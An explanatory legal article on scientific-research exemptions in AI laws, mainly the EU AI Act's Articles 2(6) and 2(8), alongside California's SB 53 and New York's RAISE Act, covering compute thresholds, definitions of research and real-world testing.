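# Scientific research exemptions in AI legislation and where their boundaries fall

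## What research exemptions are and what triggers AI laws

A research exemption is a rule that frees research, or the people and institutions who do it, from some or all of a law's duties. Many laws on artificial intelligence contain one. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, excludes both AI built purely for science and most work on a product before release. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) exempts universities in the state. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has no research exemption, but it applies only to developers of very large models, which few academic groups have trained.

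The usual reasons for research exemptions are freedom of science and the lack of compliance staff in university departments. But the companies with the most capable models are research organisations too. For them, training a new model is both an experiment and product development, so an exemption broad enough to cover a doctoral student may also cover a company with thousands of researchers. Whether an exemption protects academic work, lets large developers avoid duties, or does both depends on which event triggers the law's duties and which feature of research exempts someone from them.

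### Two kinds of law

The AI Act is a product-safety law. RTR, the Austrian broadcasting and telecoms regulator, explains that the EU legislator took the Act's roles and market terms largely from existing product rules, such as those on medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer's duties start when the product reaches someone, so the maker of an unsafe kettle has not broken product law while the kettle is still in the workshop. Article 1 of the AI Act, as archived by AGORA, accordingly sets out common rules for marketing AI systems, putting them into service and using them, but does not mention developing them.

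In California and New York, starting to train a frontier model can be enough to trigger the law. In the text of AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which is a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer who has started a training run and intends to use that much computing power already counts. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition. A company can therefore come under these laws on the first day of training, even if it has no product to sell. Some duties apply only at release, such as publishing a transparency report on each new model, but developers must report serious safety incidents even when they involve a model that nobody outside the company has used.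 SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The kind of research exemption an AI law needs depends on what triggers the law. Most research falls outside a product-safety law even without an exemption, and disputes are about when research ends. A developer-duty law is triggered by training a model, which many scientists do as research. To exempt those scientists, lawmakers have to base the exemption on who they are or how much training they do.

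### The vocabulary of the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 3*, its online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a provider as any person or organisation, public or private, that builds or commissions an AI system or a general-purpose AI model and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays. The definition does not exclude universities, but developing a system or model is not enough to make anyone a provider.

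Under the EU AI Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional purposes. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool and runs it on patients is a deployer. California and New York define the word differently. In their laws, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, so a company that only uses its own model has not deployed it.

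Placing a system or model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A free download can therefore qualify if it is supplied in the course of a "commercial activity", a phrase without a settled meaning. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, warn that offering a system for download or for use over the cloud could in principle be enough.

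Putting into service means supplying an AI system for first use, either directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. The provider specifies that purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Because the definition includes "own use", an organisation that never sells or shares anything can still become a provider. Wernick and Meding interpret "own use" as covering a system that a research institution builds for use in-house.

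This definition covers only systems, although the Act's exclusion for scientific research also mentions models put into service. The line between a model and a system is unclear, partly because the Act never defines "AI model". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg et al., 2024) describes the model as the underlying algorithm, which end users cannot use directly, and the system as the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface. In its example, GPT-4 is the model and ChatGPT is the system. Wernick and Meding think a researcher may turn a model into a system just by putting a demonstration page on a website.

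A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many applications. Large language models are the standard example. Wernick and Meding list both commercial models, such as Google's Gemini, and BLOOM, which an open research collaboration developed, as likely GPAI models.

High-risk systems are those whose failure or misuse could seriously damage health, safety or fundamental rights. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, if it is such a product itself (robot-assisted surgery, for instance), or if it serves one of a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives scoring exams, sorting CVs for recruitment and assessing credit as examples of these uses. Prohibited practices are the nine uses of AI that the EU bans outright, including social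 scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately scraping the internet for faces to fill a recognition database. The newest ban, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026.

Not all the duties apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed those for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It left the two main research exclusions unchanged. The eight older prohibitions and the rules for GPAI models already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that the delay does not affect them. A university with a language model therefore has to work out now whether the GPAI rules cover it, while the high-risk duties for a hospital's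 diagnostic device do not start until 2028.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model or system inside the organisation, whether or not the developer ever releases it. The term comes from the policy debate, and the AI Act does not define it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act call it "internal use".

### What an exemption spares a researcher

Wernick and Meding describe the main duties of a provider of a high-risk AI system. The provider must plan risk management before the system exists and continue it for the system's whole life, which for a research group would mean maintaining it after the paper has appeared. It must document its design choices, its handling of personal data and its measures against bias. It must also have backup and fail-safe plans, and keep records of all this throughout. Providers of GPAI models have separate documentation and copyright duties. Wernick and Meding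 object that an academic group outside the exemptions would face the same requirements as Meta, Google or Anthropic, without the time, budget or expertise to meet them.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs per system for certain high-risk systems. That expense would be much harder to absorb for a research group on a three-year grant than for a large company.

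The Act's often-cited maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of global annual turnover applies only to prohibited practices. For breaches of the high-risk rules, Wernick and Meding give a maximum of €15 million, and they note that penalties can apply to public bodies such as universities. The higher maximum can also be relevant to academics, since face recognition and the inference of personal traits from photographs are established research topics.

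American penalties are smaller. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers above a revenue threshold. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that stays outside these laws mostly avoids disclosure duties: publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, reporting on new models at release, sending the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and notifying it of serious incidents within days.

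A study that is exempt from an AI law such as the AI Act is still subject to other rules, including data protection law, medical law and research ethics rules.

### Four ways to let research out

Lawmakers have used four devices, sometimes several in one law: purpose, stage, institution and size.

An exemption by purpose depends on what the work is for. For example, software that scores exam papers is high-risk when a school uses it on its pupils. But a university group might build such software solely to study whether automatic scoring disadvantages second-language writers, and never grade anyone with it. The AI Act's scientific-use exclusion, Article 2(6), covers AI with a purely scientific purpose and is meant for work like this.

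An exemption by stage depends on how far development has progressed, regardless of the developer's motive. For example, a company that develops CV-sorting software to sell has no scientific aim, but under Article 2(8), the development-phase exclusion, the Act does not apply while the company trains and tests the software in its own offices. The term for such work in recital 25, one of the explanatory clauses that precede the Act's articles, is "product-oriented research", as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer. The exclusion ends when the company sells the software or puts it to use.

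New York's RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. The exemption depends on the type of institution, so an independent non-profit laboratory running the same experiment cannot rely on it. California has no equivalent exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

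Size thresholds can exempt researchers without mentioning research. A five-person start-up whose model was trained with a thousandth of SB 53's computing-power threshold has no obligations under that law, and neither does a professor with a model of the same size. The AI Act relies less on size. It lets small and medium-sized companies submit simplified technical documentation for high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger firms, but all of these companies must still submit the documentation.

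A release date or a university's accreditation is easier to verify than a purpose, which depends on the intentions of the people doing the work. They can describe their purpose as they please, and they can change their minds. This allows regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging or labelling an activity so that it falls under lighter rules. Thresholds also allow it if a developer can stay just below the line or split itself into smaller parts. SB 53 and the RAISE Act guard against the simplest form of splitting by adding up the revenue of affiliated companies.

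### Measuring training compute

Size thresholds for AI models usually rest on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, though the two state laws count operations on whole numbers as well. For language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work backwards through the model and find out how each parameter should change.

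Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes an estimated 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10), or 1.2 × 10^20, operations. The threshold of 10^26 in the California and New York laws is more than 800,000 times higher. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens of training text to reach it.

The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of them for each token, so for those models N should be the number of active parameters. The formula also covers only a single training run, whereas both state laws include the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward).

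### Four cases

Four situations put these rules under strain, and each does so at a different point.

A university trains a large language model and uploads it to a public repository alongside a paper about it. Machine-learning conferences encourage this so that other scientists can check and extend the work. Anyone can download the model, including companies that want to build products on it. The university has sold nothing, but the definition of "placing on the market" does not require a sale.

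Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic system silently. The software reads patients' scans as they come in and records its conclusions, but doctors never see them and the test doesn't affect treatment. It looks like an experiment, and no product is on sale. But the test uses real patients' data in a working hospital, and the AI Act has a separate regime, with its own conditions, for "testing in real-world conditions", meaning temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

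A laboratory can train a frontier model with money from investors or donors while having no customers or revenue and calling itself a research organisation. A law with a computing-power threshold covers such a laboratory, but an annual revenue threshold may exclude it, however capable its model is.

Finally, a large developer uses an unreleased model for AI research, including writing code, running experiments and helping to design its successor. No one outside the company has access. This is research in the ordinary sense, and it takes place before any release. But the company is also using the model every day, for a purpose it chose and for commercial ends.

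## The EU exclusion for AI made solely for scientific research, 2021–2024

### How the exclusion entered the Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its draft had no general exclusion for research. The closest thing to one was a sentence in a recital stating that the ban on manipulative AI should not stifle legitimate research that followed ethical standards and exposed nobody to harm. Most laboratory work would still have fallen outside the draft, because a product-safety law applies only from release. But the draft also covered anyone who put a system into service for their own use, which would include a university that built a high-risk system and ran it in-house.

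Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, report that legal scholars criticised the early drafts for this omission. They add that nobody reviewed the Act's likely impact on academic research during the legislative process, which they think may be why the exclusions lawmakers later added fit so badly with how AI researchers work.

The two main research exclusions in the final Act came from different institutions. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed its version in December 2022. It excluded AI systems made and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and separately excluded all research and development activity on AI systems, with no condition about release. The European Parliament adopted its version in June 2023. Its articles excluded only research, testing and development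 before release, and required that work to respect fundamental rights. Testing in real-world conditions remained subject to the Act, and the Commission could make further rules to prevent abuse of the exclusion.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act became law in 2024. They kept the Council's clause on purely scientific AI almost word for word, as Article 2(6), and took the exclusion for work before release mainly from the Parliament, as Article 2(8). They dropped the Commission's power to make rules against abuse, and added AI models to Article 2(6) because the Act by then also regulated general-purpose models. That addition is probably why the article mentions models "put into service", although the Act defines that term only for systems.

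### The wording of Article 2(6)

Under Article 2(6), the Act does not apply to AI systems or models, "including their output", that are "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Recital 25 gives freedom of science and support for innovation as the reasons for this exclusion, and partly clarifies its meaning. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

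The exclusion applies to a particular system or model, so one laboratory can have both excluded and regulated systems. Under Recital 25, the Act still covers any other AI system that people may use for research. For example, a commercial chatbot remains covered when a historian uses it to transcribe old letters.

The Act does not explain the words "including their output", but they probably deal with the Act's reach across borders. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) point out in *Red Teaming AI Policy* that the Act can apply to a system anywhere in the world if people in the EU use its outputs. Suppose a laboratory in Boston runs a research-only model of tumour growth and emails the predictions to colleagues in Lyon. Without those words, someone could argue that the emails bring the model under EU law. If a doctor in Lyon began using the predictions to treat patients, research would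 no longer be the model's only purpose, and the exclusion would be hard to defend.

To qualify for the exclusion, a system must be both "developed and put into service" solely for scientific research. Lawyers disagree about whether the exclusion also covers a system that a research group places on the market. Wernick and Meding argue that it does not. On their reading, Article 2(6) covers little beyond systems that a research institution uses in-house or supplies directly to a research collaborator. In *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (2026), Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis assume that a system placed on the market solely for research is excluded too. The Act's wording supports the narrower reading, because it defines "placing on the market" and "putting into service" separately, and Article 2(8) mentions both while Article 2(6) mentions only the second. The difference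 matters a great deal to researchers who upload their models for anyone to download.

The phrase "sole purpose" causes the most trouble. Wernick and Meding take recital 25 to mean that a system fails the test if people may use it for any product-oriented research. That seems too strict, because almost any scientific software could help somebody develop a product, so hardly anything would qualify. The recital's sentence about systems that people may use for research also begins by leaving the scientific exclusion intact, so it seems to concern systems that never qualified. A more workable reading would depend on what the developers and users intend, but intentions are hard to prove and they change, as Meszaros and colleagues stress.

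The last phrase, "scientific research and development", is also ambiguous. Stephen Wyber of the library and research campaign Knowledge Rights 21 suggests in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?* that naming the two separately could imply that research does not include development. This changes little for Article 2(6), because the exclusion covers both. It matters more whether "scientific" also limits "development". It probably does, since recital 25 deals separately with product-oriented research, which is exempt from the Act only until release.

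None of these phrases mentions universities. Meszaros and colleagues argue that the exclusion depends on whether an organisation does the work exclusively for science, and that its public or private status is at most an indication. Wernick and Meding note that some commentators would let a corporate unit such as Google Health use the exclusion under certain circumstances.

### When the purpose changes

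The exclusion in Article 2(6) depends on both the purpose of development and the purpose of use, so there are four possible combinations. Meszaros and colleagues analyze all four using hypothetical cases, mostly medical. The table gives their conclusion and an example for each combination.

| Purpose of development | Purpose of use | Excluded from the Act? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only research | Only research | Yes | A university builds a system that analyses cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory |
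| Only research | Something else | No | A hospital starts diagnosing patients with software that scientists built for a study |
| Something else | Only research | Unclear | Developers set out to build a patient-screening system, change their minds, and use it only for research on medical images |
| Something else | Something else | No | A hospital's research unit builds a lung-cancer diagnostic system and uses it in routine care |

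The unclear combination arises in two different situations. In one, a company develops a system for diagnosing lung cancer and sells it to a university, which uses it only for research and never in a patient's care. Meszaros and colleagues are certain that the system is not excluded, because the company did not develop it solely for research. Recital 25 supports them. The university loses little from this result, because it is only a deployer and has far fewer duties than the company, which is the provider. The company has to meet most of its duties anyway to sell the system to hospitals.

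In the other situation, a hospital team starts developing a system to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs of patients' skin. Partway through, the team decides to keep the system for research, finishes it with that aim and never uses it for anything else. Read literally, the exclusion does not cover this system, because the team had patient care in mind for part of the project. Meszaros and colleagues find that result illogical and leave the case open. One solution would be to judge the purpose of development when the developers finish the system. The melanoma system would then qualify and the commercial one would not, which fits recital 25. But the Act does not specify when to judge the purpose, and no court has had to decide the question.

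The Article 2(6) exclusion may matter less in the melanoma case than it seems. Most of the Act's high-risk categories depend on a system's intended purpose, and a program meant only for studying archived photographs does not diagnose anyone. It would probably not count as a medical device, so the high-risk duties would not apply to it even without the exclusion. The exclusion matters more where the Act regulates a system for what it does. Reading people's emotions, for example, is a high-risk use even if the people running the software only want to know how accurate it is.

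Research projects can also become commercial. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model built purely for science loses its excluded status retroactively if it later proves valuable. Recital 25 suggests that it does not, and that the developer has to comply when a system that came out of research is placed on the market or put into service. But a provider of a high-risk system must document its training data and design choices, so a research group that kept no such records would have to reconstruct them, even if its doctoral student left two years ago. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) ask whether someone would have to check a trained model for compliance back to its origin, and call that practically impossible. They probably overstate the difficulty, since a developer could retrain the model on documented data, though a small group may be unable to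 do that either.

### Research on prohibited practices

Researchers sometimes study things the Act bans. Wernick and Meding give two examples: *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a widely used dataset for face recognition, and a paper on facial recognition by the psychologist Michal Kosinski.

The prohibitions do not apply to a system that meets the conditions of Article 2(6), because the article excludes it from the whole Regulation. A laboratory can therefore build a manipulative chatbot to study how manipulation works, as long as it does so solely for scientific research.

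Whether the exclusion applies can depend on whether researchers build a system or buy it. For example, a psychology group might want to test whether software can read boredom on students' faces during lectures. The Act bans emotion recognition in education, except for medical and safety uses, and the ban covers using such a system as well as selling it. If the group writes its own software solely for the study, Article 2(6) excludes the software from the Act, so the ban does not apply. If the group buys a commercial product, the product remains under the Act, and using it for the same experiment in the lecture hall would appear to be illegal.

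Data protection law and ethics review still apply to the group's study. Under recital 25, researchers should in any event follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Article 2(6) does not make this a condition of the exclusion, but a regulator could decide that a study that ignored those standards was not scientific research.

### Broad and narrow ideas of research

The AI Act never defines scientific research, which complicates that argument and most others about the exclusion. According to Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, no other EU law defines it in its binding provisions either. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) regard the missing definition as a gap in the Act, because early product development can look just like research. Data protection law and copyright law are the obvious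 places to look for a definition, but they support different interpretations of the term.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, relaxes several rules for scientific research. For example, researchers can reuse personal data collected for another purpose and can sometimes refuse to erase it. Under Recital 159, scientific research should be interpreted broadly, to include technological development, applied research and "privately funded research". But this, too, is only a recital. Meszaros, Minari and Huys (2022), in *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services*, argue that member states can therefore adjust the scope, so it varies across the EU. They also cite a warning from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, that a company doing research might read the rules as permission to keep personal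 data indefinitely.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, has tried to make the idea more precise. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which it put out for consultation in April 2026, list six factors:

- a methodical and systematic approach
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field
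- results that others can verify, and that the researchers share
- autonomy and independence for qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in a new way

Work that meets all six criteria is presumed to be research. If it doesn't meet some of them, the organisation has to justify calling it research. A commercial motive is acceptable as long as it isn't the only one. In the EDPB's example of work that fails, a retailer's marketing staff analyse customers' purchases and publish nothing.

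The research exception in EU copyright law depends instead on the type of institution. It lets "research organisations" and cultural heritage institutions, such as public libraries and museums, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining for scientific research, even if the owners have objected. Everyone else must respect a properly recorded objection, known as an opt-out. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters*, sets out the conditions for counting as a research organisation. Its main aim must be scientific research, or education that includes research. It must also either work on a non-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. No company with decisive influence over it may get preferential access to its results. The organisation may still partner with companies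 and use their technology for the mining.

The Hamburg Regional Court in Germany applied this test to AI when the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website for a dataset that developers use to train AI models. The court ruled for LAION because it regarded making the dataset as non-commercial scientific research, even though companies later trained commercial models on it and some LAION members did paid work for such companies. The court focused on what LAION itself was doing and paid little attention to who benefited afterwards.

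EU law also contains a narrower definition of research. Kluwer Copyright Blog quotes recital 25 of the Data Governance Act, a 2022 law on data sharing. The recital covers research under any organisational or financial structure but leaves out companies' research aimed at "developing, enhancing or optimising products or services". If that definition applied to the AI Act, most corporate laboratories would not qualify for the Article 2(6) exclusion, whereas many would under recital 159 of the GDPR.

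### A joint project under three laws

The EDPB's guidelines use a hypothetical project to show how much the choice matters. A start-up working on generative AI wants to study bias in AI models. It teams up with a university faculty and applies for funding from a foundation that requires established scientific methods, ethical review and public results. The university's ethics board reviews the project, and the partners publish a peer-reviewed paper. The start-up may still use the results commercially.

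Under the GDPR, the project is scientific research for both partners. The EDPB finds that it meets five of the board's six factors and does not discuss the sixth, the project's potential to add to scientific knowledge. The EDPB does not count the commercial use against it.

Copyright law treats the partners differently. Suppose they need a large collection of news articles to test the models. The university is a research organisation, so it can mine any articles it can lawfully access, even if the publishers have opted out, and it can use the start-up's software to do so. Unless the start-up reinvests all its profits in research or has a recognised public mission, it is not a research organisation itself and must honour the opt-outs. An institute that the start-up founded for the project would not qualify either if the start-up controlled it and saw the results before anyone else.

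Suppose the partners build a CV-sorting system to find out how bias arises, and run it on real applications from volunteers. The exclusion in Article 2(6) of the AI Act depends on the system's purpose, not on whether either partner is a research organisation. Both partners want a paper, but the start-up also wants a better product, and on the ordinary meaning of "sole purpose" that second aim rules out the exclusion. While the product is unfinished, the partners may still be able to rely on Article 2(8), though that protection also has limits.

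Quintais links the two laws more closely, arguing that when a research organisation mines text and data for scientific purposes, its mining is largely exempt from the AI Act as well. He stresses that this is not a blanket exemption and that models which later reach the market need a fresh assessment. His reading makes sense for the copyright duties of general-purpose models, but it is less convincing as a guide to Article 2(6), because either test can be met without the other. A hospital can be a research organisation and still run an AI system in routine care that the Act fully covers, while a company that is not a research organisation can qualify for the exclusion by building a system purely for science.

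The EU may soon have a definition of scientific research, which the Commission proposed adding to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The proposed definition closely resembles the last two of the EDPB's factors, adds ethical standards, and states that research may also further a commercial interest. Wyber describes the dispute in the Parliament, where the two lead negotiators have tabled opposing versions. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's would drop the sentence about commercial interests and limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments would confirm that developing and testing AI can be scientific research, and others, from the far left and the far right, would rule it out.

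A definition in the GDPR would not bind anyone applying the AI Act, but Wyber expects it to become a reference point for other EU laws. It could affect how Article 2(6) is read. If the definition allows scientific research to have a commercial side, a company that hopes to profit from a study might still claim that research is its "sole purpose", and the start-up in the EDPB's example would have a decent argument. The objection is that this reading would leave the word "sole" with little meaning.

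### Too easy to abuse or too narrow to use

Critics worried that the exemption would be abused before the Act was finished. In *The AI Act’s Research Exemption*, Colonna (2023), a law professor at Stockholm University, argued that the draft ignored how modern research works. Projects now cross disciplines and mix public and private partners, and she argued that treating research as something separate gives those partners room for regulatory arbitrage. Public bodies as well as companies could use the exemption to avoid duties that would otherwise apply to them. Article 2(6) of the final Act still treats research as separate. Meszaros and colleagues describe the obvious way to exploit this, in which a company develops a model under the guise of science, avoids the early costs of compliance and turns to the market later.

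The cost of compliance gives companies an incentive to claim the exclusion. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that it can reach €400,000 for some systems, far above the Commission's estimate for certain high-risk systems. They look for precedents in other fields, and whaling is a good one. Japan used a scientific exemption from the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. In American patent law, by contrast, courts have rejected several defendants' attempts to present money-making activities as experimental use. The International Court of Justice did rule against an earlier Japanese whaling programme in 2014, after comparing its design with its stated scientific aims. A judge could test a claim under Article 2(6) in the same way, by asking whether the work looks like an experiment. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is so far little documentation of companies avoiding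 the AI Act by any route.

The wording also means that a company would gain less from abusing the exclusion than these precedents suggest. A company cannot sell a product under Article 2(6), and the exclusion ends as soon as anyone uses the system for something besides research. A company that only wants to postpone compliance until launch has little need for Article 2(6), since Article 2(8) already covers ordinary product development. Article 2(6) adds the freedom to use a finished system, so the main risk is that an organisation will use AI in its own operations and call it research.

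Constantino and van der Linden describe a case in which an authority with discretion over whom to investigate might let a risk-assessment model choose people, "if only to see what the results would be". This would not be lawful under Article 2(6), because the choices affect real people and research is no longer the only purpose. But the people under investigation would have no way of knowing that a model had picked them, so they could hardly challenge it. The Act has no procedure for claiming the scientific exclusion, and an organisation that relies on it does not have to notify anyone. The same difficulty arises with AI companies that use unreleased models in their own research.

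Many academics have the opposite complaint. Bizzaro and Napolitano, of the Bruno Kessler Foundation, an Italian research institute, consider the exclusions too narrow and unclear to be very useful, and blame an outdated division between commercial and non-commercial research. They cite the legal scholar Michèle Finck, whose 2025 article on the Act is titled *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*. Their main evidence is the GDPR. They say its special rules for research proved more formal than effective, and the accompanying safeguards became bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions. They expect the same of the AI Act. The analogy is plausible, but they do not name a project that the Act has stopped or delayed.

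Meszaros and colleagues give examples of who could fall outside the exclusion. Some public funders support only projects that include a company, even when the research has no foreseeable application. A university that accepts such a grant may later struggle to claim that its sole purpose was scientific. They also mention groups that give away models for disaster response or for predicting disease. If giving a model to a government agency counts as real-world use, such a group could face the full set of duties even if it never intended to make money. If it stopped, commercial suppliers might take its place.

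Both complaints can be right because they concern different organisations. A university with an industrial partner has a grant agreement that names the company and describes the commercial hopes, so anyone can see that its purposes are mixed, while an organisation that quietly runs a system on its own premises has no such document. Interoperable Europe, an EU portal for public administrations, reports that stakeholders have asked the Commission to clarify in more detail how the research exemptions work in practice.

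## The EU exclusion for development before release, and where real-world testing begins

### Work on an unfinished product

Article 2(8), the development-phase exclusion, keeps research, testing and development work on AI systems and models outside the AI Act until someone places them on the market or puts them into service. The article, reproduced in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still requires developers to follow other EU law during this work. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

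Article 2(8) excludes activities, whereas Article 2(6) excludes particular systems and models. Suppose a start-up trains CV-sorting software on old job applications, finds that it marks down people with career breaks, and rewrites it. The Act does not apply to this work, and starts to apply only on the day a recruitment agency receives the first copy. The start-up's motives make no difference, and Meszaros and colleagues confirm that a developer can rely on the exclusion while planning to sell the product. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, similarly reads recital 25 to mean that the Act would cover product-oriented research before release if Article 2(8) did not exclude it.

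Commercial developers get this protection because the Act regulates what products do to people, and an unreleased product reaches hardly anyone. If the exclusion covered only academics, a company would need risk files and quality controls for every prototype, including the many it discards. Universities also benefit, often more easily than under Article 2(6), because a group whose exam-scoring software never leaves the laboratory does not have to prove that its sole purpose was science. Wernick and Meding think researchers can hardly foresee when their work crosses from scientific research into research and development, especially in partnerships with companies. This matters much less before release, because Article 2(8) covers both.

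The exclusion can end without a sale. A start-up that begins sorting its own job applicants with software it is developing has put the system into service for its own use. The Act defines "putting into service" only for systems, not for models on their own. Under a literal reading, a model that its developer never markets could therefore stay in the development phase indefinitely, which is one reason lawyers disagree about internal deployment at large AI companies.

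A company that sells version one of a system while building version two in its laboratory can probably still use the exclusion for version two, which nobody outside the company has received. It cannot use the exclusion for an experiment on customers of version one, because that version is already on the market.

The duty to follow other EU law matters for some safety research. For example, a company might test an unreleased image generator by trying to make it produce child abuse material. The AI Act's new prohibition on systems that generate such material would not stop a laboratory test, but criminal law still applies to the images. A recital in the 2026 amending regulation lists red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) among the activities that a defence under national law may cover, so the testers depend on their own country's criminal law.

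### Does the clause add anything?

The legal scholar Michèle Finck has questioned whether Article 2(8) adds much. The clause excludes everything that happens before someone places a system on the market or puts it into service, but the Act's duties don't start until then anyway.

Perhaps lawmakers only wanted to reassure developers. Hermanns and colleagues note that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out, "for some reason", models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This overlap suggests that the negotiators cared more about reassurance than about avoiding repetition, but courts usually try to give every provision its own effect.

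The exclusion in Article 2(8) matters because some of the Act's rules do not depend on release. Someone can be a deployer of a system that is not on the market, and the prohibitions cover use as well as sale. Suppose a company builds software that reads employees' emotions and tests it on volunteers from its own staff in its laboratory. The laboratory is a workplace, so without Article 2(8) an authority could argue that the company was already using a banned system. With the exclusion, the company can finish the experiment, though it cannot sell the software in the EU. It could apparently still develop the software in Europe for customers elsewhere, because "placing on the market" refers only to the EU market.

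Other rules apply from release but concern earlier work. Article 10, for example, requires developers to train high-risk systems on data that meets certain quality criteria. The exclusion in Article 2(8) prevents authorities from enforcing this rule during training, but anyone who later releases the system must then show that the data met the criteria. A company that intends to sell its system will therefore do much of the work early anyway. The exclusion most benefits those who never release anything, such as academic groups with prototypes and companies with abandoned products.

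Article 2(8) also cannot be read literally, because parts of the Act are about development before release. For example, Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments, lets developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. According to the recitals, providers should be able to do this while preparing to comply, which usually means before release. If the Act did not apply at all at that stage, developers would lack the permission when they needed it most. The sensible reading is that Article 2(8) removes duties but leaves permissions in place, though the text does not draw that distinction.

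### When a test leaves the laboratory

The exception for real-world testing gives Article 2(8) its most practical limit. Article 3(57) defines such testing as having these features:

- it is temporary
- it tests an AI system for its intended purpose
- it takes place outside a laboratory or other simulated environment
- its aim is to gather reliable data and to check that the system conforms to the Act

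Under the definition, the test does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service if it meets all the conditions in Article 57 or Article 60. The two lawful routes are a regulatory sandbox supervised by an authority (Article 57) and a test outside a sandbox (Article 60). If a developer ignores the conditions, an authority could treat the test as the system's first real use and hold the developer to all the duties of a provider.

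The Act does not define "real-world conditions". Meszaros and colleagues infer from the procedures that real-world testing means putting a system into service in a controlled environment. They consider the lack of a definition important because the term's meaning determines when a project leaves the laboratory and comes under the Act.

The last feature in the list could leave some tests outside the definition. A university team may want to know how accurate its system is without caring whether the system conforms to the AI Act. Taken literally, the definition would not cover the team's test, so Article 2(8) would still exclude it from the Act. The developers who thought least about compliance would then have the most freedom, which lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted. An authority could reply that accuracy is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so measuring it is a check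 on conformity whatever the team calls it.

The procedure in Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems. A museum that tries out an ordinary chatbot guide on visitors is testing in real-world conditions but has no Article 60 procedure to follow. This gap is mostly harmless because the Act imposes few duties on such chatbots. Article 60 also does not lift the Act's prohibitions, so the company with the emotion-reading software can test it in the laboratory but cannot use the procedure to test it in a customer's office.

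### Testing in a regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which an authority lets a developer build, train and test an innovative AI system for a limited time under supervision. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. The EU's AI Office may also open one for the systems it supervises, which are mainly systems in very large online platforms and products built on the developer's own general-purpose model.

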